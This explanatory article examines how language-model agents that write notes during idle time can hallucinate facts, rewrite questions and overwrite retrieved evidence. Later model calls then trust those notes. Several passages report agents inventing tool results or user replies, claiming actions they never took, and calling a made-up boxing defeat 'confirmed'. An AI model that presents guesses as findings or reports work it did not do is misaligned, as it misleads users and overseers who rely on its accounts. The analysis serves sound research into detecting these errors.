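# Hallucinated pre-generated context in multi-step LLM agents

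## Why agents write context before they are asked

Pre-generated context is text that a language model writes before the question or tool result it will be used for arrives, and that software later adds to the model's prompt. Developers of AI agents adopted the idea to use time when the model would otherwise be idle. Answers come sooner and often cost less when the text is correct, but an error in it means the model starts its next task from a false premise.

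### Models, agents and observations

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can draw only on what it learned in training and on its context window, the text it reads before it writes, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. *Context Recycling for Long-Horizon LLM Inference* (Thomas, 2026) describes each call as starting with no memory of earlier ones, and the window as the only way outside knowledge can reach the model. In most AI products, "memory" is therefore text that a program saved and pasted into a later prompt.

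An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reasons about what to do, calls a tool (a web search, a code interpreter, a database, sometimes another agent), reads the result and reasons again. The result is called an observation, and it becomes part of the context window.

*IdleSpec* (2026), a paper from KAIST, Amazon and Together AI on how agents can use their waiting time, includes an example of the questions these agents work on: how far apart in age were the boxers Mike Tyson and Tyson Fury on the days of their first defeats? An agent will usually need to search separately for each defeat and each birth date, then do some arithmetic, and each step depends on what the earlier observations turned up.

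Models also hallucinate, which means they state as fact things that neither their input nor the world supports. In one run on the boxing question, the model wrote that Tyson was born on March 6, 1966, and nothing in the wording showed that the date was false. An earlier search in the same run had already returned the correct date, June 30.

### Idle time

Agents wait in two situations. One is the gap between a user's messages. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that even an "always-on" agent spends most of its time asleep. An event such as a message or a timer wakes it, and it works for a while, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. The gap can last a few seconds while the user types, or several days. Much of the material the next question will be about is often already available, since the codebase, documents and conversation history remain available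 between messages.

The other wait comes mid-task, while a tool runs. *IdleSpec* reports that tool calls took more than 12.5 times as long as the model's reasoning on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions in which the agent writes and trains its own models. Single waits ranged from less than the time of one reasoning step to more than ten times that. The paper also reports that on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, about a quarter of tool calls came back before the model could have finished one reasoning step, which leaves no time to prepare anything.

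Between messages, the model has the background material but not the user's next question. While a tool call is running, it has the task and usually a specific piece of information to look for, but the result has not come back yet.

Developers fill these gaps to shorten waits and avoid repeated work. Models tend to do better on hard problems when they reason for longer, but the user then waits, sometimes for minutes, and a single query can cost tens of dollars. Work that the model finishes before the question arrives doesn't add to that wait. It also saves repetition, since a model answering five questions about one contract would otherwise work out the same clauses five times. Extra drafting during a tool call barely lengthens the task because the agent is already waiting for the result, although somebody still pays for the tokens.

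Letta's *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), an announcement from a company that builds agents with persistent memory, gives another reason. Background work does not have to be fast, so a developer can give it to a larger and slower model. In Letta's example, GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet prepares notes for GPT-4o-mini, which talks to the user. The model call that writes the notes is the sleep-time worker, and the call that later reads them and answers or acts is the executor. In Letta's design, the agent that talks to the user has no tools for editing its core memory, and only the sleep-time agent can change it. Letta's documentation page, *Sleep-time agents*, labels the feature experimental.

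### Sleep-time compute

The standard formal account comes from Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, the research paper behind Letta's feature. They split a prompt into a context c, which exists early, and a query q, which comes later. Ordinary answering is then

T_B(q, c) → a

where a is the answer and T is any way of spending computation once the question is in, such as a long chain of reasoning or many sampled answers from which the system picks the best. B is the budget for that work. The field calls it test-time compute.

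During idle time the model has c but no q, and it performs a different step:

S(c) → c′

Here the prompt asks the model to draw inferences from c, anticipate what the user might ask, and rewrite c into a more useful form. In practice the model calls a function that replaces the stored context with new text, and it may do so up to ten times. When the query arrives, the last step is

T_b(q, c′) → a

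with b much smaller than B. Two features of this step matter later on. The rewritten context c′ goes into the prompt in place of c, so the executor need not see the original at all. And because the worker wrote c′ without knowing q, one c′ can serve any number of questions about the same material.

A problem from the paper's test set illustrates the three steps. Yusuf has 10 square yards of grape field that bears 87 grapes per two-thirds of a square yard, and he can harvest every 12 months. How many grapes can he harvest in 2 years?

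Ordinarily, the model gets all of this at once and does the whole calculation while the user waits. Ten square yards contain 10 ÷ 2/3 = 15 plots of two-thirds of a square yard each. At 87 grapes per plot, one harvest yields 15 × 87 = 1,305 grapes, and two harvests yield 2,610.

In the idle step, the model gets the facts about the field without the final question. It can compute the 15 plots and the 1,305 grapes, and it can predict that the question may be about a total over several years. A plausible c′ would be "The field yields 1,305 grapes a year, 2,610 over two years and 3,915 over three."

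When the question comes, the executor finds the answer, 2,610, already in the notes. It would still have had one multiplication to do if the question had been about four years, and the notes would have been useless if the question had been about the price of grapes.

Lin and colleagues scored each question by the probability that a base model, Llama 2 70B, assigned to it given the context. Yusuf's question was the most predictable in the easier of their two sets of word problems. The least predictable was about two people walking to a grocery store, and it added 48 minutes wasted on a coffee that the context had never mentioned. Preparing in advance helped more when questions were more predictable.

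### How much it saves

To measure the gains, Lin and colleagues split existing mathematics problems into a context and a question. They tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on Stateful GSM-Symbolic, which has 7,500 grade-school word problems at two difficulty levels. They tested the reasoning models o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on Stateful AIME, which has 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of an American mathematics competition.

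On both datasets, models with a prepared context needed about a fifth of the test-time compute to reach the same accuracy. Using more compute in the idle step then raised accuracy by up to 13% on the word problems and up to 18% on the competition problems. For the word problems, the idle step produced several versions of c′ in parallel, and the executor received all of them. Five versions generally worked better than ten. For the competition problems, the idle step used a higher reasoning setting.

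The saving in money depends on reusing c′ across questions. For a third dataset, Multi-Query GSM-Symbolic, o3-mini wrote about ten additional questions for each context. When ten questions shared one c′, the average cost per query fell by a factor of up to 2.5. That figure assumes that a token generated while a user waits costs ten times as much as one generated in the background. The ratio is based on the price of low-latency computing, and a developer who pays the same rate for both would save less. The saving also shrinks with fewer questions per context, because the cost of the background work is spread over fewer answers.

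The fivefold figure applies to small test-time budgets. When the executor had a large budget for the word problems, the ordinary method did slightly better, possibly because c′ contained irrelevant material that distracted the model, as the paper suggests. Among the reasoning models, o1 gained little. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the results are better evidence that the method can work than of how much a developer would save today.

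Testing on mathematics problems also makes the idea look somewhat better than it would in agent tasks. In a mathematics problem, every statement in c is true, and the worker only has to calculate from it. An agent halfway through a web search has an incomplete and possibly mistaken picture, so a worker that tries to prepare before the next observation arrives has to fill in what is missing.

### What gets written in advance

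Inferences like Yusuf's 1,305 grapes are only one of the things that systems now prepare:

- Inferences: a conversational agent can go back over a user's past messages and consolidate them before the next chat, in Letta's account.
- Predicted answers: ContextForge, the open-source system that Thomas built, reruns the previous day's 50 most common database queries every night.
- Forecasts about code: a coding assistant can study a repository and anticipate debugging strategies before the programmer asks, an example from Lin and colleagues.
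- Draft plans: the agent in *IdleSpec* writes candidate next steps while a tool is still running.
- Nightly reports: the feature that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* help page describes did research overnight, based on a user's past chats, and delivered it in the morning.

OpenAI has since moved that last kind of work into scheduled tasks, and other companies sell something similar. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns and rewrites its stored memory. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first. In a later article, *The components of agent memory* (2026), Anthropic says the difficulty is that the model must decide what is worth remembering "before it knows what's next".

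Some kinds of pre-generated text are riskier than others. A rerun database query returns a real figure, though it may be out of date by the time someone reads it. A draft plan may turn out badly, but it is recognisable as a proposal. A guess about what a user meant, or what a search will find, reads like a fact once it is in the notes.

### The difference from speculative decoding

Computer systems have long done work in advance based on a guess, and the best-known example for language models is speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model then checks the whole draft in one pass, keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and discards the rest. Rejected tokens waste a little computation but don't appear in the output. Some agent systems do the same with whole actions. A fast model guesses the next tool call and starts it early, and a slower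 model verifies the guess.

Sleep-time compute also speculates about both the user's query and the reasoning that will help answer it. As Lin and colleagues point out, it differs in that the generated tokens go into the prompt "regardless of the user's actual query", even when the guess was wrong. In the three steps above, the system never checks c′ against the query or the original context to decide whether to discard it.

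Suppose the worker had multiplied by two-thirds instead of dividing, and had written that Yusuf's field yields 580 grapes a year. The executor's prompt no longer contains the original context and its reasoning budget is small, so it has little chance of catching the error and will probably answer 1,160.

In May 2026, *IdleSpec* described this failure in working agents. When a model freely writes context for a future query it has only assumed, it can include hallucinations that mislead later reasoning. The executor treats the invented statement as true and answers or acts on it, sometimes even though an earlier observation had supplied the correct fact.

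## How a guess becomes a written fact

To write a useful note, a sleep-time worker has to guess what information the executor will need and fill in any facts it does not have yet by guessing. The note is fully useful only if both guesses are right, but the executor receives it either way.

### The odds of a good note

Suppose a worker has a 60% chance of anticipating the question and an 85% chance of getting every fact in its note right. (These numbers are only an illustration.) If the two chances are independent, the note is right on both counts 0.60 × 0.85 = 51% of the time. The full breakdown is:

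| | All facts right | At least one fact wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question anticipated | 51% | 9% |
| Question missed | 34% | 6% |

True facts about the wrong question mostly take up space, although they can distract the executor. False statements are worse, and the 9% is the most dangerous group because its false statements may be relevant to the question, which makes the executor more likely to use them.

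Longer notes are more likely to contain an error. If each statement has a 95% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, a note with three statements has an 86% chance of being entirely correct, while a note with ten has a 60% chance.

The 60% chance of anticipating the question also looks optimistic. In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built ProAct, an agent that uses the time between messages to predict a user's next requests and prepare material for them. They tested it on invented conversations in which some requests follow naturally from earlier ones. For instance, a user who has just learned a savings account's interest rate will probably ask about its fees. ProAct anticipated 703 of the 1,572 requests labeled predictable in the benchmark, or 45%. An earlier system, adapted for comparison, anticipated 32 requests.

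Using 45% instead of 60% lowers the share of notes that are right on both counts to 38%. The benchmark also provides a sheet of true facts for each conversation, so ProAct had little need to make the second guess.

Attempts to predict an agent's next tool call have had similar success. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) had models guess a customer's next message in a simulated online shop, and then the database calls it would require. The models predicted 22% to 38% of the calls correctly. On questions that took several Wikipedia searches, the best result was 46%, with three guesses allowed per call. *Reducing Latency of LLM Search Agent via Speculation-based Algorithm-System Co-Design* (2025) reports a typical rate of about 40% for a search agent.

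Systems that predict calls can tolerate being wrong more than half the time because a program can compare each predicted call with the real one and discard mismatches. Prose notes are much harder to check this way. In sleep-time compute, 49% of notes have something wrong with them, and these go into the prompt along with the good ones.

The calculation is a little too pessimistic, since a note can help without predicting the exact question. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving a model only the context and having it guess the most likely question and answer it. This did much worse than sleep-time compute on the same problems. So the exact questions were hard to guess, but the notes still helped, presumably because they contained intermediate results that many questions share.

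### The worker's instructions

Lin and colleagues published the worker's prompt. The model plays a "digital companion" that reorganises its memories by calling a function, `rethink_memory`, at every step. They tell it to draw "all logical conclusions and potential hypotheses possible" from what it has. If uncertain, it should consider the possible conclusions in its internal monologue and then "state the most likely new facts that would replace the old facts".

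That is a reasonable way to maintain notes about a user. When someone mentions moving from Boston to Denver, the assistant should replace the old city, because a note listing both would cause confusion.

It works less well when the new "fact" is the worker's own inference. Suppose a user mentioned a conference in Lisbon and later asked about trams in Porto. The worker might assign a 45% probability to a trip to Porto, 35% to a trip to Lisbon and 20% to no trip. If it follows the instruction, it writes "The user is travelling to Porto." This is the most likely option, but it is still more likely to be false than true. The executor can't read the worker's internal monologue, so it doesn't receive the percentages or the other two options.

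The function has no separate input for the worker's confidence either. Its three inputs are the new text, the name of the memory block to write to, and the name of the block the information came from. The published code overwrites the target block with the new text and ignores the source name. The function's built-in description includes an instruction to replace outdated information with "the most likely truths". A worker could still write "probably" in the text, but neither the prompt nor the code instructs it to.

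Repeated calls can make this worse. On each call, the worker combines the block's current contents with material from another block and writes a new version. By the second call, the trip to Porto is already in memory, and the worker may infer more from it, such as which airport the user needs.

The request for all potential hypotheses also makes notes longer. Each extra hypothesis is another statement that could be false, so the arithmetic above applies here too.

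*IdleSpec* tested sleep-time compute with a different, shorter prompt. For the competition mathematics problems, Lin and colleagues had added an instruction telling the worker that it would see part of a problem now and the rest later, and that it should make as many inferences as possible, predict how the problem might continue and compute results that could help. The prompt printed in *IdleSpec* follows this instruction almost word for word. The main change is that it tells the worker to produce "insights, structural frameworks, or intermediate steps" instead of computing results.

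Though small, those edits change the task a lot, because an agent waiting for a search result lacks facts that a mathematics problem would state. If the agent makes as many inferences as possible at that point, some will be guesses about what the search will find.

The printed *IdleSpec* prompt has no instruction to state the most likely facts, so that instruction can't fully explain the errors in the runs described below. Neither prompt has an instruction to separate known facts from guesses.

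*IdleSpec* tested whether the exact wording of its adapted prompt mattered. Across three versions, average accuracy on GAIA with Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 44.0% and 44.5%. All three were light edits of the same mathematics template, so the test does not show whether an explicit request to mark guesses would have helped.

### How rewriting removes doubt

Models also tend to drop expressions of doubt even without being told to pick the likeliest fact. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Another model then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average opinion of 129 human annotators more closely than a typical annotator's did.

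Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the rewrites differed in certainty from the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as to make it less certain. In one case, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind the breastbone. A small model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased this as a statement that the disease was the cause.

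Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. On the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first rewrite. Belem and colleagues did not test sleep-time workers, but a worker may rewrite its notes up to ten times, and each rewrite is another chance to raise their certainty.

Memory products show the same tendency more starkly. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two tools that turn conversations into stored facts. Given a remark such as "a user mentioned Alice was promoted", mem0 stored that Alice's clearance is "admin". Both products recorded the hedged remark as fact in all ten trials, while a simple store that kept the original words never did.

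Models often drop doubt when they compress text, even when the doubt is written down. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 uncertain claims in two forms, one with the doubt in brackets after the claim and one with the source and level of certainty in labelled fields. Models then compressed each claim, together with several unrelated notes, into a very small space. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 14% of the bracketed versions and 30% of the labelled ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 41% and 56%, respectively.

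Some of the losses were claims that the model dropped altogether, which is fairly harmless. But under the looser of the two limits, 25 words for eight notes, Haiku kept 28% of the bracketed claims as bare facts, compared with 11% of the labelled ones. Both limits were severe (the other was 12 words), and a sleep-time worker with more room might do better. However, `rethink_memory` accepts only free text, so any doubt the worker expresses is likely to be in the form that is more easily lost.

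### The World Cup question

*IdleSpec* prints excerpts from runs in which these errors reached the final answer. Two come from runs of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require several searches. The researchers picked questions on which *IdleSpec* succeeded while both sleep-time compute and an agent with no idle-time work failed, so the runs can illustrate how an error happens but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

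The first question is which country held the football World Cup when a London club last won the Champions League, Europe's top club competition, counting only results up to August 1, 2024. The last London club to win was Chelsea, in May 2021. France had won the World Cup in 2018 and held it until Argentina won in December 2022, so the answer is France.

In the sleep-time run, the agent began with four searches for lists of winners, which returned no results. The worker then wrote that Chelsea had won the Champions League in 2012 and on May 29, 2021. It also wrote that Chelsea is a club in London, England, and concluded that the country associated with the winning club is England. The executor submitted "England" without ever searching for the World Cup holder.

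Each of the worker's statements about Chelsea is true, but the worker replaced the original question with one about where the winning club is located. The new question is trivial because the original already specifies a club from London. Someone who checked the note line by line against an encyclopaedia would have found nothing wrong until the conclusion, and even the conclusion correctly answers the easier question.

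The agent without idle-time work also misread the question. It searched for the country that won the World Cup in 2021, learned that there was no tournament that year and that Argentina won in 2022, and answered "Argentina". So a small model can make this kind of mistake without prepared notes. But this agent did look up the World Cup, whereas in the sleep-time run the note contained a finished answer before the agent had searched for the second half of the question.

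### The Tyson and Fury question

The second run is on the boxing question, about the difference between Mike Tyson's and Tyson Fury's ages at their first defeats. The expected answer, in years only, is 12. Earlier searches had returned the date of Tyson's first defeat, February 11, 1990, and several candidate dates for Fury's.

The worker's note changed Tyson's birth date from June 30, 1966, to March 6. It also gave the date of Fury's first defeat as "Confirmed as March 24, 2023 (vs. Dmitry Bivol)". Fury has never lost to Bivol, who boxes in a lighter weight class. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported after Fury's fight in December 2024 that both of his professional defeats had been to Oleksandr Usyk. The first was on May 18, 2024.

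The agent's searches had turned up the May 2024 fight, but the worker dismissed it in the note as "the rematch or a subsequent loss". The note omitted a doubt, included a reason to ignore the correct evidence, and used the word "confirmed" for a fight that never took place. The worker then calculated ages of 23 and 34, and the executor submitted the difference, 11.

*IdleSpec* describes the executor as inheriting both errors, but only the one about the Bivol fight changed the answer, by one year. Tyson lost in February 1990, so he was 23 whether his birthday is in March or June. Fury was born on August 12, 1988, so he was 35 on May 18, 2024, but would have been 34 on the invented date in March 2023.

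The false birth date could still have caused a wrong answer later. If the next question had been about Tyson's age on a day in April or May, an agent relying on the same note would have given an age one year too high.

The other two runs on this question also contain errors, including the one that *IdleSpec* counts as a success:

| | Tyson's age | Fury's age | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 23 | 35 | 12 |
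| No idle-time work | 23.62 | 36.36 | 12.74 |
| Sleep-time compute | 23 | 34 | 11 |
| *IdleSpec* | 22 | 34 | 12 |

The paper attributes the failure of the agent without idle-time work to formatting, because the agent gave a decimal where the question called for whole years. Its arithmetic was also wrong. Fury was 35.77 years old on May 18, 2024, which would make the difference 12.15. The agent's figure of 36.36 matches his age at the December rematch with Usyk, so it seems to have calculated from the wrong fight even though it had listed the right date.

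The *IdleSpec* run had the correct dates for both births and both defeats, but its program printed ages of 22 and 34. Each was a year too low, so the errors cancelled out. None of the three runs got Fury's age right. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would miss these errors, as well as any false statement in a note that didn't affect the result.

### Four kinds of error

The two notes contain four kinds of error. They are worth separating because a developer would have to look in different places to find them.

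- Changed question: the worker answers something other than what the user asked, as in the World Cup run. Looking up the facts won't reveal this. Somebody, or some program, has to compare the note with the original wording of the task.
- Invented fact: the worker writes something that no source supports, such as the defeat by Bivol. A search for Fury's record would have exposed it. Some inventions are harmless or even lucky, and in another published run a guessed list of names happened to include the right answer.
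- Overwritten evidence: the worker replaces a fact that the agent has already retrieved, as it did with Tyson's birth date. This should be the cheapest error to catch, since the correct value is in an earlier observation, but only if the software has kept that observation.
- Alternative closed too early: the worker settles a question that the evidence had left open. The searches returned several possible dates for Fury's first defeat, and the worker could have listed them for the executor to check.

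One note can combine several of these. In the Fury note, the worker answered an open question with an invented fact, then used it to dismiss a date the agent had already found.

An agent can close a question too early without stating anything false about the world, by misjudging its own action. *IdleSpec* also tested reflection, in which the agent evaluates the action it has just taken while it waits for the result. The agent sometimes judged a good action to be a mistake before the result had arrived, and that judgement affected what it did next. On the hardest GAIA questions, reflection lowered accuracy noticeably compared with doing nothing during the wait.

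## How this differs from hallucination in a single answer

If someone asks a chatbot who first beat Tyson Fury and it falsely replies that Dmitry Bivol did, in March 2023, the user can see the claim and look it up. In the boxing run from *IdleSpec*, the worker wrote the same false claim in a note, but the executor submitted only the number 11, which contains no sign of the claim about Bivol.

Both failures start with a model stating something untrue. They differ in most other respects:

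| | Hallucination in a single answer | Hallucination in pre-generated context |
|---|---|---|
| When the model makes the error | After reading the question and any evidence | Before the question or the tool result exists |
| What the error is about | Usually a fact | A fact, the question itself, or both |
| What the false text becomes | An output | An input to a later model call |
| Who sees it | The user | Often nobody |
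| How long it lasts | Usually one reply or conversation | Until someone or some program corrects the note |
| How many answers it can affect | Usually one | Every answer that draws on the note |

Some of these differences are matters of degree. A chatbot's wrong answer also stays in the conversation, where it can mislead the model later, and a model can misread a question that is in its prompt. But a user who reads a wrong answer can object before the next message, while nobody can object to a note before the agent uses it unless the developer has set up a review.

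The last row matters most for cost and risk. In the sleep-time compute experiments, Lin and colleagues saved the most money when ten questions shared one rewritten context, but those questions would also share any error in it. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of getting a certain fact wrong, and ten answers depend on that fact. If the model works the fact out separately for each answer, and the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one answer is wrong but almost no chance that all ten are. If it works the fact out once and stores it, there is a 5% chance that all ten answers are wrong, and otherwise the fact causes no errors. The average number of wrong answers is the same in both cases, half an answer in ten, but when the fact is stored, the errors occur together and agree with one another.

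### Where it fits in current taxonomies

Researchers usually divide the hallucinations of ordinary language models into factuality errors, which contradict real-world facts, and faithfulness errors, which contradict the model's input. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents and sorts their hallucinations into five types by the stage at which they occur: reasoning, execution (choosing and calling tools), perception, memorization, and communication between agents.

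A memorization hallucination occurs when an agent "implicitly assumes its memory to be accurate and reliable" and acts on it without checking. The memory may be out of date, invented, or a mixture of several records. This type includes retrieval errors, in which the agent recalls irrelevant or nonexistent information, and update errors, in which it wrongly changes or deletes stored information.

The definition describes the executor well, but the worker's part is harder to classify because one kind of note can fall under three of the five types. Replacing Tyson's correct birth date was an update error. Turning the World Cup question into one about a club's location was a reasoning error, because the worker misunderstood the goal. If the worker and the executor count as two agents, handing over the note was also a communication error, because the worker passed false information to the executor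 as if it were reliable.

The survey's formal account of an agent shows why the fit is awkward. At each step the agent updates its memory like this:

m_{t+1} = L_M(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

Here m is the memory, a is the action, o is the observation that follows the action, and L_M is the procedure that updates the memory. The agent uses the new memory to revise its picture of the situation, then plans its next action from that picture. In this account, memory changes only after an observation arrives. The formal loop has no step for a worker that writes during a tool call, before it has o_{t+1}.

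Most of the causes of false memories listed in the survey involve poor storage, retrieval or summaries of real events. The closest match to a worker's guess is an agent filling a gap in its initial memory, such as a missing date, with an assumption.

Memory errors had also received less attention than other kinds. Lin, Ning and colleagues compared ten families of countermeasures and found work applying all ten to errors in generating plans, but only three to errors in memory retrieval and five to errors in memory updates. They found no work applying self-verification, in which an agent checks its own output, to either kind of memory error.

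In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) classified the agent's actions instead. They counted an action as a hallucination if it was unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history, or what the agent currently observed. They ran agents on websites, coding tasks and simulated office work, froze each run just before a decision where a model was likely to go wrong, and asked a range of models for the next action. Another model, o4-mini, rated each action as faithful, hallucinated or in between. In one test, a simulated colleague asked the agent a question that its context couldn't answer, and the agent replied "1-2 weeks". Overall, the models (mostly from 2024 and early 2025) hallucinated in 26% to 44% of cases.

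Zhang and colleagues kept only decisions for which the context contained enough evidence to choose correctly. A false note can break that condition. If an executor reads in a false note that Fury first lost in March 2023 and calculates his age on that date, it is faithful to its context, so by this definition it has not hallucinated. If the earlier search results are still in the prompt, they contradict the note, and an action that is faithful to the note can be unfaithful to them.

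The closest case in the benchmark is a history containing a mistaken action that the environment has explicitly reported as an error. A false note comes with no such warning. Even with the warning, models hallucinated in 7% to 40% of cases.

Some definitions leave a similar gap. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, defines memory hallucination as a failure to stay consistent with information established earlier. An executor that repeats a false note is consistent with it, so the definition doesn't cover this error. *Agent-Diff* (2026), which tests agents on business software, has a category for information that appears nowhere in the run's record, the prompt or the tool responses. This excludes a false note, because the note appears in the prompt. The worker's own mistake, the Bivol defeat, is easier to classify. It is a clear example of the "hallucinated intermediate results"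 that *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes in its hallucination category.

### Why checking the final answer is not enough

In the World Cup run, the executor's final answer matched the note in its prompt, so comparing the answer with the prompt would have revealed nothing wrong. Comparing it with the correct answer, France, would have revealed an error, but not whether it came from the searches, the note or the executor's reading of the note. *IdleSpec* traces the error to the note using the record of the whole run.

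Checking an answer against the prompt can even penalise the right behaviour. If the executor had ignored the note and answered "France" from its training, a checker would have found no support for that answer in the note.

Another common test is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, list it among the detection methods that need no outside evidence. The test relies on invented details varying between attempts. If the model reads the same false note in every attempt, its answers are likely to agree, and the agreement would look like a sign of reliability.

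### Finding the responsible step

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats finding the source of an error as a separate task. A model is given the record of an agent's run and determines whether it contains a hallucination. If so, the model identifies the step responsible and explains what went wrong.

In their definition, a step is responsible if correcting it, and letting the agent continue from there, would turn a wrong final answer into a right one. When several steps qualify, the earliest counts:

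t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y_gt and y(τ^(t)) = y_gt }

Here τ is the run, y(τ) is its answer, y_gt is the correct answer, and τ^(t) is the run with step t corrected. In the boxing example, the definition would probably pick out the worker's note, since an executor with the right dates could have reached 12. But it applies only to runs with wrong answers, so no step would have qualified if the note's only error had been Tyson's birth date.

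The dataset has 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, averaging 7.6 steps per run. Of these runs, 443 contain hallucinations. Human annotators sorted the hallucinations into five categories (planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use) and 14 subcategories. Identifying the responsible step was difficult for people too. Annotators initially agreed on it 77.9% of the time and settled the remaining cases by discussion.

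When given the whole run at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 13 models tested, identifying the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 was better at detecting that a run contained a hallucination, but it identified the right step only 32.7% of the time. Showing GPT-5 the run one step at a time raised this to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens.

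Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on them, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 19.4%. Longer runs were also harder. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more. The benchmark is probably harder than a random sample of runs, because Liu and colleagues left out runs on which four AI judges fully agreed.

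Newer models seem to do better, though the numbers are hard to compare. Qiu and colleagues took real agent runs, planted one error in each, and mixed them with clean runs. GPT-5.4 scored best in English, classifying 72.4% of runs correctly. In Chinese, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 64.6%, and most other models scored close to the 50% that guessing would give.

Of the faulty English runs that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised as faulty, it also identified the right step in 76.2%. A model that recognised 70% of faulty runs and found the right step in 76% of those would locate 53% of the errors overall. A single planted error is also easier to locate than the errors in a note like the one about Fury, which contained several.

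Studies of agent failures in general, not just hallucinations, give similar results. The best configuration of *FALAT* (2026), which traces dependencies between steps, found the exact step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 126 runs that had failed naturally, and the best method identified the decisive step 45% of the time.

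Even these scores can overstate a method's ability, because a method can score well by learning where the labelled steps tend to be. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on one set of retail tasks, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time. Always naming the last step would miss a false note, because the executor's answer always comes after it.

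Errors in notes written between sessions are also harder to trace. The records in *AgentHallu* consist of steps, each with a thought, an action and an observation. If a worker writes a false note overnight, the record of the next morning's run won't include the step where the error began, so an investigator would need the worker's log too.

### Invented tool results and planted text

An agent can also invent a tool result or a person's reply when nothing has come back. Zhang and colleagues observed agents making up a reply from a user who had not answered, then carrying on as if the reply were real. *Agent-Diff* has separate categories for claiming an action the agent never took and for describing something that does not exist, such as a file the agent never created.

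A developer can often catch these by comparing the agent's text with the log of tool calls. That comparison is less conclusive for a sleep-time worker, which is meant to write before the evidence arrives, so a missing tool result does not by itself show an error. The two failures overlap when a worker presents a guess as a finding, as it did with the Bivol fight.

Planted text is false or manipulative material that an attacker puts where an agent will read it. A hallucination may leave the same false statement in the executor's prompt, but it has a different source. Lin, Ning and colleagues describe agent hallucinations as errors that usually arise within the agent, without anyone trying to cause them. A security filter that screened only outside material would have let the Bivol note through, because the agent's own model wrote it.

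## Why later steps believe the notes

An executor that finds a date in its notes could look it up, but in the original sleep-time compute experiments, most versions of the executor had instructions not to redo work already in the notes. Even without such instructions, models tend to accept text in their prompt. How readily they do so depends on the text's wording and its place in the conversation. Models trained to reason at length recover from errors better than others.

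### Instructions not to recompute

Lin and colleagues controlled how much the executor reasoned about the word problems by giving it one of five prompts, numbered level 0 to 4. At levels 0 to 3, they told it to look in the notes for likely questions, answers and intermediate reasoning, to use these "rather than thinking on the spot", and not to "recompute anything that already exists" in the notes. At level 4, they told it to check that the information was correct before using it, explain each step, and recompute any number it took from the notes.

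An executor that follows the level 0 prompt doubles the figure in the false note about Yusuf's field (580 grapes a year). At level 4, it would try to recompute the 580, but the notes replace the original context, so it could do this only if the worker had copied the field's size and yield into them. Otherwise, it could check only that twice 580 is 1,160, which is correct.

Checking also uses the computation that the notes were meant to save. Suppose, for illustration, that solving a problem from scratch takes 1,000 tokens and answering from the notes takes 200. An executor that rechecks every answer spends about 1,200 tokens while the user waits, more than it would without notes. If it rechecks a random fifth of the answers, the average falls to 400 tokens, but it misses four-fifths of the errors.

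Along with distracting material in the notes, this trade-off may help explain why preparation stopped helping at the largest budgets, since an executor that redoes the work gains little from having it done in advance. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a programming test where an agent had to work out which files to change. Preparation cut the tokens needed by a factor of up to 1.5 at low budgets, but the ordinary method could do better at high ones.

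Some checks take much less work than the original task, such as comparing Tyson's birth date with the earlier search result. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), a study of lessons that agents extract from past runs, found that reusing the lessons without scrutiny can make agents perform worse. Its system links each lesson to the records behind it so that an agent can reassess the lesson later.

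Lin and colleagues did not test the "do not recompute" instruction separately. Their five levels also differ in how much the model writes, and they did not plant errors in the notes. The prompts therefore gave the executor a reason to trust its notes, but the results don't show how many errors went uncorrected as a result.

### Confident wording

Models will also act on a stored claim when nobody has told them to trust it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon had an agent approve or refuse an employee's access requests. The agent's memory contained the false claim that the employee, Alice, was an administrator, when her real clearance was "viewer".

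When the claim was a plain statement, all five models wrongly approved 81% of the requests. When it included the word "probably", Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 approved none, and the other three models approved 24% to 40%. Most models treated "reportedly" much like a plain statement, however. The stated source made less difference than the wording. Attributing the plain claim to an official "system of record" changed nothing, and attributing it to a user clearly lowered the rate only for Haiku, to 47%.

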